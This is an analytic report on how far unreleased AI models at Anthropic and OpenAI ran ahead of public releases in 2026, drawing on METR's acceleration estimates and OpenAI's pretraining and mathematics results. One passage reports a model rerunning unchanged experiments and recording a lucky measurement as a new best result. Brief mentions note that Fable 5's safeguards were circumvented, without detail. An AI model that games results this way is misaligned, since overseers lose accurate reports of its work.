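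Mythos Preview gives little support to the idea that progress inside a lab is gradual. Anthropic's staff had more warning than anyone else because they could watch the signs accumulate during training, but they also saw a jump. The company called the improvement in cybersecurity "a striking leap", and the model was well above its predecessors on the company's own index.

### What the model did for Anthropic's own research

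Anthropic denied that AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. The company gave some external reviewers more detail but would not publish it, so the public cannot check the claim. If Anthropic is right, a large hidden gain can occur without AI research automation.

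A poll from March gives weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview then helped with the next models. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more they produced with the model than without any AI. The median answer from 130 employees was four times as much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The poll was informal and voluntary, which probably favoured enthusiasts, and respondents picked from a list of options. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and points to METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

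In a smaller survey, 18 employees judged whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that some would have changed their answers after discussing the question, as had happened with an earlier model.

Because experiments still need computing power, Anthropic estimated that the reported fourfold gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast, and that a doubling would take a gain about ten times larger. A simple formula allows a comparison with other estimates:

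progress multiplier = (productivity gain)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain in output is needed to double progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the true gain at 1.6 rather than 4. Todd expects this to make progress about 1.2 times as fast, which implies a higher e of about 0.39. With that exponent, the staff's fourfold figure would make progress 1.7 times as fast.

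| Productivity gain | Multiplier with Anthropic's exponent | Multiplier with Todd's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 (staff poll) | 1.3 | 1.7 |

At 15 ECI points a year, a fifteen-week lag hides 4.3 points of progress. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2, the lag hides 5.2 points, and at a factor of 1.7 it hides 7.3. Even at 1.7, most of the hidden progress would have happened without help from AI.

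Tests of the model's research ability are more informative than the polls, though they don't measure the speed of research directly. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution involved five key insights. The model found four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, implement and test those four. But the problem was well defined and the model could check its answers quickly, which is often not true of AI research.

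Anthropic also studied 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic chose only cases where a human had gone wrong, the test can't show that the model generally has better judgement than the researchers.

In the first weeks of internal use, some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan rather than discovering something itself. In one optimisation task, it ran about 160 further experiments, most with unchanged code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result.

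Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. By June, it reported that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mainly in engineering, but was well short of doubling the pace of progress. The on-trend score of Mythos 5 is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic may have settled much of Mythos 5's design before its staff had Mythos Preview.

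### Government restrictions in June

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

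Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The restriction lasted about 18 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would start to return on 1 July.

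The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its American staff, so some of the company's researchers lost access to the models as well. AI Futures Notes accepts that the order may have held up internal use but points out that it did not delay development. At the usual pace, 18 days of development adds less than one ECI point.

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction two weeks later. On 26 June, it announced its new flagship in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said that only a small group of trusted partners could use it at first, at the government's request. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, but objected to making such a process permanent. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access, 13 days after the preview.

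GPT-5.6 Sol also gives a rough idea of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. OpenAI reports that the two models perform comparably on ExploitBench, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. If Anthropic had never released Fable 5, the public could still have bought a model with similar underlying ability on this test about nineteen weeks after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. However, OpenAI limits what customers can do with that ability, and a single benchmark is weak evidence of the models' value for AI research.

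### Do the dates show a trend?

OpenAI staff were using GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship, at least 27 days before its release, but the public record doesn't show when they started. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that on 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so staff were using the model by then. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced a rollout that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

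| Model | Earliest known date inside | Public access | Known lag | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | About 7 months | Testing and further training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2024 (training) | June or October 2024 | 2–9 months | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | By December 2024 | None by December 2024 | Open | Cost of serving, or disappointing results |
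| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first internal use) | Through Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks | Security |
| Claude Fable 5 | Some weeks before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, then again from 1 July | Some weeks, then an 18-day break | Testing, then a government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some weeks before 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days after preview, plus some weeks | Testing, then a government request |
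| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 27 days | Security |

The table doesn't support a trend in either direction. Only Mythos Preview has an exact date for first internal use, and its lag ends with the release of a different model. The lags for the older models are counted from training, which probably makes them look longer than if they were counted from first internal use. The difference between seven months for GPT-4 and fifteen weeks for Mythos Preview could reflect a real shortening or just the different starting points. The table also leaves out any model that a company never mentioned, and those could have the longest lags.

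A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that progress before April 2024 was about 8 ECI points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag put the public nearly 5 points behind. At 15 points a year, a fifteen-week lag puts it slightly more than 4 points behind. By this measure, the public was about as far behind in early 2026 as it had been before GPT-4's release. The actual gap in 2026 was probably wider, because Mythos Preview was above the trend.

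The reasons for delaying release have clearly changed, but it is less clear whether the length of the delay has. Large models become cheaper to serve as companies learn to transfer their abilities to smaller ones. Models can also speed up testing, and OpenAI already uses its own to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards. But security concerns, the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, are likely to grow as models become more capable. The two government restrictions each lasted less than three weeks, which matters little at the current pace of research. If research ran ten times as fast, as it does at OpenBrain in June 2027, an 18-day restriction would cover about as much progress as six months does now.

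## METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about progress inside a lab comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic's internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

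METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research usually gets harder as it advances, and much of AI progress depends on growth in computing power, so a company would need much more of some other input to progress noticeably faster.

### What METR could examine

METR's investigation occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic shared its benchmark scores for unreleased models and its records of how efficiently it trains them. It also provided figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, along with staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR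 interviewed key staff about fifteen times.

Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its findings therefore depend on scores that Anthropic measured. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis. They probably knew more about the question than anyone else, but an outsider who works this way can catch a mistake in the company's records only if it causes a visible inconsistency.

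METR also had dates that earlier analysts lacked. Its assessment uses the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. If an analyst instead dated released models by their launch and unreleased ones by their first internal use, the unreleased models would score too high for their date. With a fifteen-week lag between first internal use and launch, and progress of 15.5 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, the error would be about 4.5 points, and the chart would show an acceleration even if there had been none.

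### How much faster

METR's main measurement is how fast AECI scores are growing. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two.

According to Brinsa, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty about which models to include. The result also depends on how the index spaces out tasks of different difficulty. If it places the hardest tasks further apart, the newest models appear to have gained more by solving them. METR tried other assumptions and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well.

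When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was already improving, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. METR lists an unusually slow start among its reasons for caution. If Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, as Todd had suggested, it could have doubled its pace without the whole field doing so.

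The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of computing power. METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in practical effects.

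Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about two, though some disagreed. They considered more than the benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The table applies each estimate to Mythos Preview's fifteen-week lag.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress hidden by a fifteen-week lag, in months at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
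| Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 6.6 (5.2–9.7) |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 | 3.8–10.0 |
| With all developers' models | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | 6.9 (4.5–10.3) |

Without any acceleration, the same lag would leave the public about three and a half months of progress behind. On METR's central estimates, the public is about twice that far behind, which is still much less than in the extreme case where AI speeds up progress tenfold.

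### Does the acceleration appear only in unreleased models?

On 7 October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast, low-cost model (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). In its system card, Anthropic estimated that progress across the company had become 1.7 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because METR added data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. It is unclear from this explanation whether Anthropic's figure already included some older unreleased models.

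Some readers took the difference as proof that outsiders had been missing the acceleration altogether. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that AI progress can be seen to be speeding up only when internal models are counted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

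Taken literally, Wildeford's claim is too strong. Public models had already shown the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of it falls after that change, and the doubling at Anthropic would be in addition to it. But even for the past year, Anthropic's estimate was well above 1 before METR added the newest models. The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is also small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

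The blogger makes the claim more carefully. He writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that its rate had not otherwise changed. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in June. On this view, an estimate of 1.7 could be the average effect of one large jump.

A one-off jump, however, should affect the estimate less as time passes. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and soon after October 2025 they jump by an extra 5. By June they have risen 15 points in eight months, which is 1.5 times the normal pace. By October they have risen 20 points in twelve months, which is only 1.33 times the normal pace. Each new model on the old slope would pull the estimate back towards 1, but the estimate went up when METR added newer models.

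This is only a rough test, because Anthropic and METR may have fitted their lines differently, and noise alone could move the estimate by 0.2. But METR also thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. The unreleased models therefore matter mainly as evidence about the shape of the curve. In June, someone with access only to released models had good reason to believe the old pace had returned.

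The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the unreleased models by the codenames Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's data also include a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

These dates suggest a moderate gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Model 4 had finished training at most about two months before METR published. At 1.9 times the old AECI pace, two months of unreleased progress would be about 5 points, or nearly four months of progress at the old pace. Two months is also an ordinary length of time for testing. Model 2 had been unreleased for at least three months, but the public may have had something as good by 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The gap could be larger if staff were using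 early versions of Model 4 before its training ended, as they may have done with other models.

The three models give more support than Mythos Preview did to the view that progress inside Anthropic was gradual. They finished training within about four months of one another, and their scores fit a steeper slope at least as well as a sudden leap. But Anthropic reported an error of about 3 points either way for Mythos Preview, and with an error that size on each model, three models can't rule out a series of smaller jumps.

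### How much of it comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other possible explanations include hiring and better methods that people found without AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

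METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff said that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom does it alone, though there were early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training.

The 80% applies to the increase in speed, so it can be combined with the AECI estimate:

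progress multiplier = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

On these figures, Anthropic's progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The 1.9 comes from data, but the 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. If AI caused only half of the increase, the multiplier would be 1.45.

AI 2027 counts only algorithmic progress, so an overall multiplier of 1.72 corresponds to about 2.4 in its terms. OpenBrain doesn't pass 2 until January 2027, which fits the blogger's view that Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. If the overall multiplier is only 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, algorithmic progress is about 1.5 times as fast, a rate OpenBrain reached in early 2026. METR's range therefore includes values that would put Anthropic ahead of the scenario and values that would put it well behind.

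Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, about double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

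Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much would have to be true for a fourfold productivity gain to be literally correct. Anthropic would have to be equally happy with AI or with technical employees who had no AI but could work four times as fast without getting tired. The speed-up would have to apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

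The power formula that related productivity to progress for Mythos Preview can also be applied here. A true twelvefold productivity gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast with the exponent implied by Anthropic's estimates, and 2.6 times as fast with the one implied by Todd's. METR's figures imply a multiplier of 1.72, which would require about a fourfold gain with Todd's exponent and about an 18-fold gain with Anthropic's. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion, but so are much smaller gains, and nobody has measured the exponent well enough to say which is right.

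Code output is a check that doesn't rely on employees' impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used economic models to estimate how this affected researchers' total output. Every model he tried gave a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful if AI writes more lines for the same job. Others at METR disagreed with him. Under the same two exponents, a twofold gain would make progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, so coding agents would have to far more than double researchers' output to account for METR's result.

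Before its investigation began, METR had warned about relying on surveys. In May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. It recommended larger samples and more detailed response options. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it. By October, METR believed that roughly this was happening.

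### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic uses a doubling of progress due to AI as a marker in its risk assessments, so its public statements focus on whether it has reached that point. In an August risk report, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high on them for further improvement to show.

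METR also read a private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

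Both descriptions are accurate for 1.97, but they leave different impressions. A member of the public could read the August report and reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. About twelve weeks later, when METR published, the public learned how close the private estimate was to 2. If the pace of progress had doubled, those twelve weeks included nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace.

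METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its 15 July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further. Her reading of the investigation and of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

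In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development", and that external testing was consistent with this. Anthropic's statement and METR's findings can both be correct. METR's total of 1.9 includes causes other than AI, and the part due to AI comes to about 1.7 on METR's central figures. "Sustained" also means that an acceleration has to last for some time before it counts. But at the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives an AI-driven multiplier of 2.4, which could conflict with Anthropic's statement.

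With a threshold defined this way, researchers will tend to recognize an acceleration late, when the faster models are already in use. They have to observe the faster pace for long enough to call it sustained, then decide how much of it AI caused, which even Anthropic's own staff couldn't agree on.

In September, Anthropic published another measure, its R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on what those models classified as leading.

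This steep rise is compatible with the gradual speed-up METR found, because the share of research Claude leads can rise much faster than research speeds up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, making it 1.35 times as fast. Larger gains would have to come from helping people with the other 74%. This agrees with what staff told METR, that AI mostly assists. The February figure also supports METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025, because Claude was then leading almost none of the research.

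Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection is based on a few months of data from one company, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. Anthropic said in the Opus 5.5 card that the model was still far from substituting for its researchers.

### The redactions

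METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The benchmark estimate of 1.9 is the easiest part for outsiders to assess, since METR published its interval and the results under other assumptions. Outsiders have much less information for assessing why METR thinks AI caused 80% of the increase.

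The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within twelve months, and it saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate again. It isn't confident in the finding about limits, because its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits, so an outside expert who suspects that, say, experiments will soon run short of computing power can't check whether METR considered the right evidence.

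Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research by an amount that was hard to determine. He also said the investigation showed why outside evaluators are useful, though it was separate from Anthropic's later commitment to embed some in the company.

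McCandlish's argument is strongest for details of methods. If Anthropic has found a more efficient way to train models, describing it would help rivals directly. The argument is weaker for figures on the size of the acceleration, but METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. Some of those estimates might reveal which line of research was succeeding, so Anthropic may have had a reason to hide them too. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a commercial interest in what the report revealed. Outsiders can't judge whether each deletion was necessary.

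The blogger thezvi endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report without giving it to other developers. McCandlish said that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

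## Unreleased models in mathematics, and OpenAI's pretraining figures

Anthropic kept much of the evidence about its pace out of METR's published report, but OpenAI released a measure of progress that it had tracked internally for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a late November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, showed how well the company's successive models predict computer code, from GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to a model that OpenAI had not released.

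OpenAI's pretraining figures are relevant to the claim that progress inside a lab is gradual. They changed little for almost three years, then improved steeply in 2026. During that steep improvement, an internal model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, and OpenAI's own researchers were surprised.

### How log-perplexity works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the start of the sentence, looks up the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and repeats this for each token. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

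Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8:

log-perplexity = −(ln 1/4 + ln 1/2 + ln 1/8) / 3 = (1.39 + 0.69 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would get the same score. If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate" and changes nothing else, the score falls to 1.16. Any score converts back into a typical probability, in the sense of a geometric average:

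typical probability of the correct token = e^(−log-perplexity)

### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

Pachocki links several values to the abilities that appeared with them. The second column converts his figures.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
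| About 0.76 | 47% | An internal model | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The typical probability of a correct token rose by only seven percentage points from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, but the difference compounds over a longer text. A fall of 0.15 in log-perplexity makes each correct token 1.16 times as probable on average, so a correct passage of 100 tokens becomes about three million times as probable.

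OpenAI moved down this scale unevenly. Going through the points on Pachocki's chart, the blogger thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, followed by a huge drop by GPT-6.2 and another to the next internal model.

During the flat years, the best public models improved faster than before on Epoch's index. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Anyone at OpenAI who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

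In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR guessed that AI played a much larger role at Anthropic, causing about 80% of the acceleration by October. The two judgements concern different companies and different measures, so both could be right. If Pachocki is right, a lab's unreleased models can move sharply ahead with only modest help from AI, as Anthropic said had happened with Mythos Preview.

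### Doubts about the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi, who thinks this is unlikely but possible. OpenAI admits that there is little test data.

The flat stretch after GPT-4 may be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with longer tokens produces fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. If the new one cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, so real progress after GPT-4 could fail to show on the chart. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

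The dates may also make the last part of the fall look too steep. Raschka's copy of the chart plots models by "release or evaluation date", so OpenAI may have dated released models by their launch and the unreleased one by its internal test, an error that METR avoided at Anthropic. But the fall begins with GPT-5.3, so the date of one internal model can't explain all of it.

The test is narrow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test uses a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. A company could improve its models' results on this test by putting more code into their training data, without making them better at other kinds of text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. Pachocki says he chose the measure because OpenAI relies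 on it most, and concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2.

Log-perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but leaves its score unchanged. No model can reach zero, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Near the minimum, small improvements in the score could correspond to large gains in ability.

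Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. The case for this depends on whether a score predicts a model's abilities. He accepts that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68–0.70. The blogger thezvi also questions whether the lower score caused the leap in mathematics, since so much else was improving at the time. The figures are better evidence of a large improvement in 2026 than of a set of thresholds.

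### What the public saw

The first public sign came in May 2026, with an internal OpenAI model's solution to a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine counts the problem among the decades-old ones that AI has solved.

In September, OpenAI made a much bigger claim about one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of them. Encouraged by this and by a "step change in performance" of an internal model, they set AI agents to work on all the open ones. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, OpenAI had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published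 three days later, smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Astra's public rollout began on 3 September, when the agents were already at work. OpenAI was therefore already using a much more capable model internally when customers first got access to Astra, its new flagship.

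The proof doesn't show how much of the advance came from the model alone. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at a time, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had just solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI followed the same route as the two men, who had been using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Some critics accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, an accusation the company strongly denies. If a promising route already existed, the result makes the model's jump in ability look larger than it was.

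OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the last. But on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the accompanying paper did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that many people consider the result credible, though it has no formal recognition, and that the company does not intend to claim the prize.

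Later in September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, but did not identify them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI released the details on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. These came from the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The enormous effort that OpenAI put into Navier–Stokes therefore can't explain most of the results.

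The model could not solve everything. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, about eleven for each group of results the company published. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI warns that others could contain errors. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company did not publish its prompts, and that the independent mathematicians it consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

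### The October and November proofs

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a rotating needle needs. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* dates the models' proofs to 18 and 16 October respectively. Lean versions of both were ready a day later, and OpenAI published the proofs for specialists to examine.

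The third result took longer to reach the public. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's models proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it rests on sound mathematics. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics website, quotes OpenAI's statement that the models produced the proof on 9 September. The company waited until it had completed the Lean version on 16 October before giving the work to a committee of five physicists.

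On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied that the Lean code proved the right statement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published the roughly one million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

Ten days later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are spread out and perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics. He had worked with Claude, but his announcement did not specify the version, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. A later report, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), identifies it as an internal one. Alpöge set the direction, building on a 1969 method for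 a similar problem, but wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

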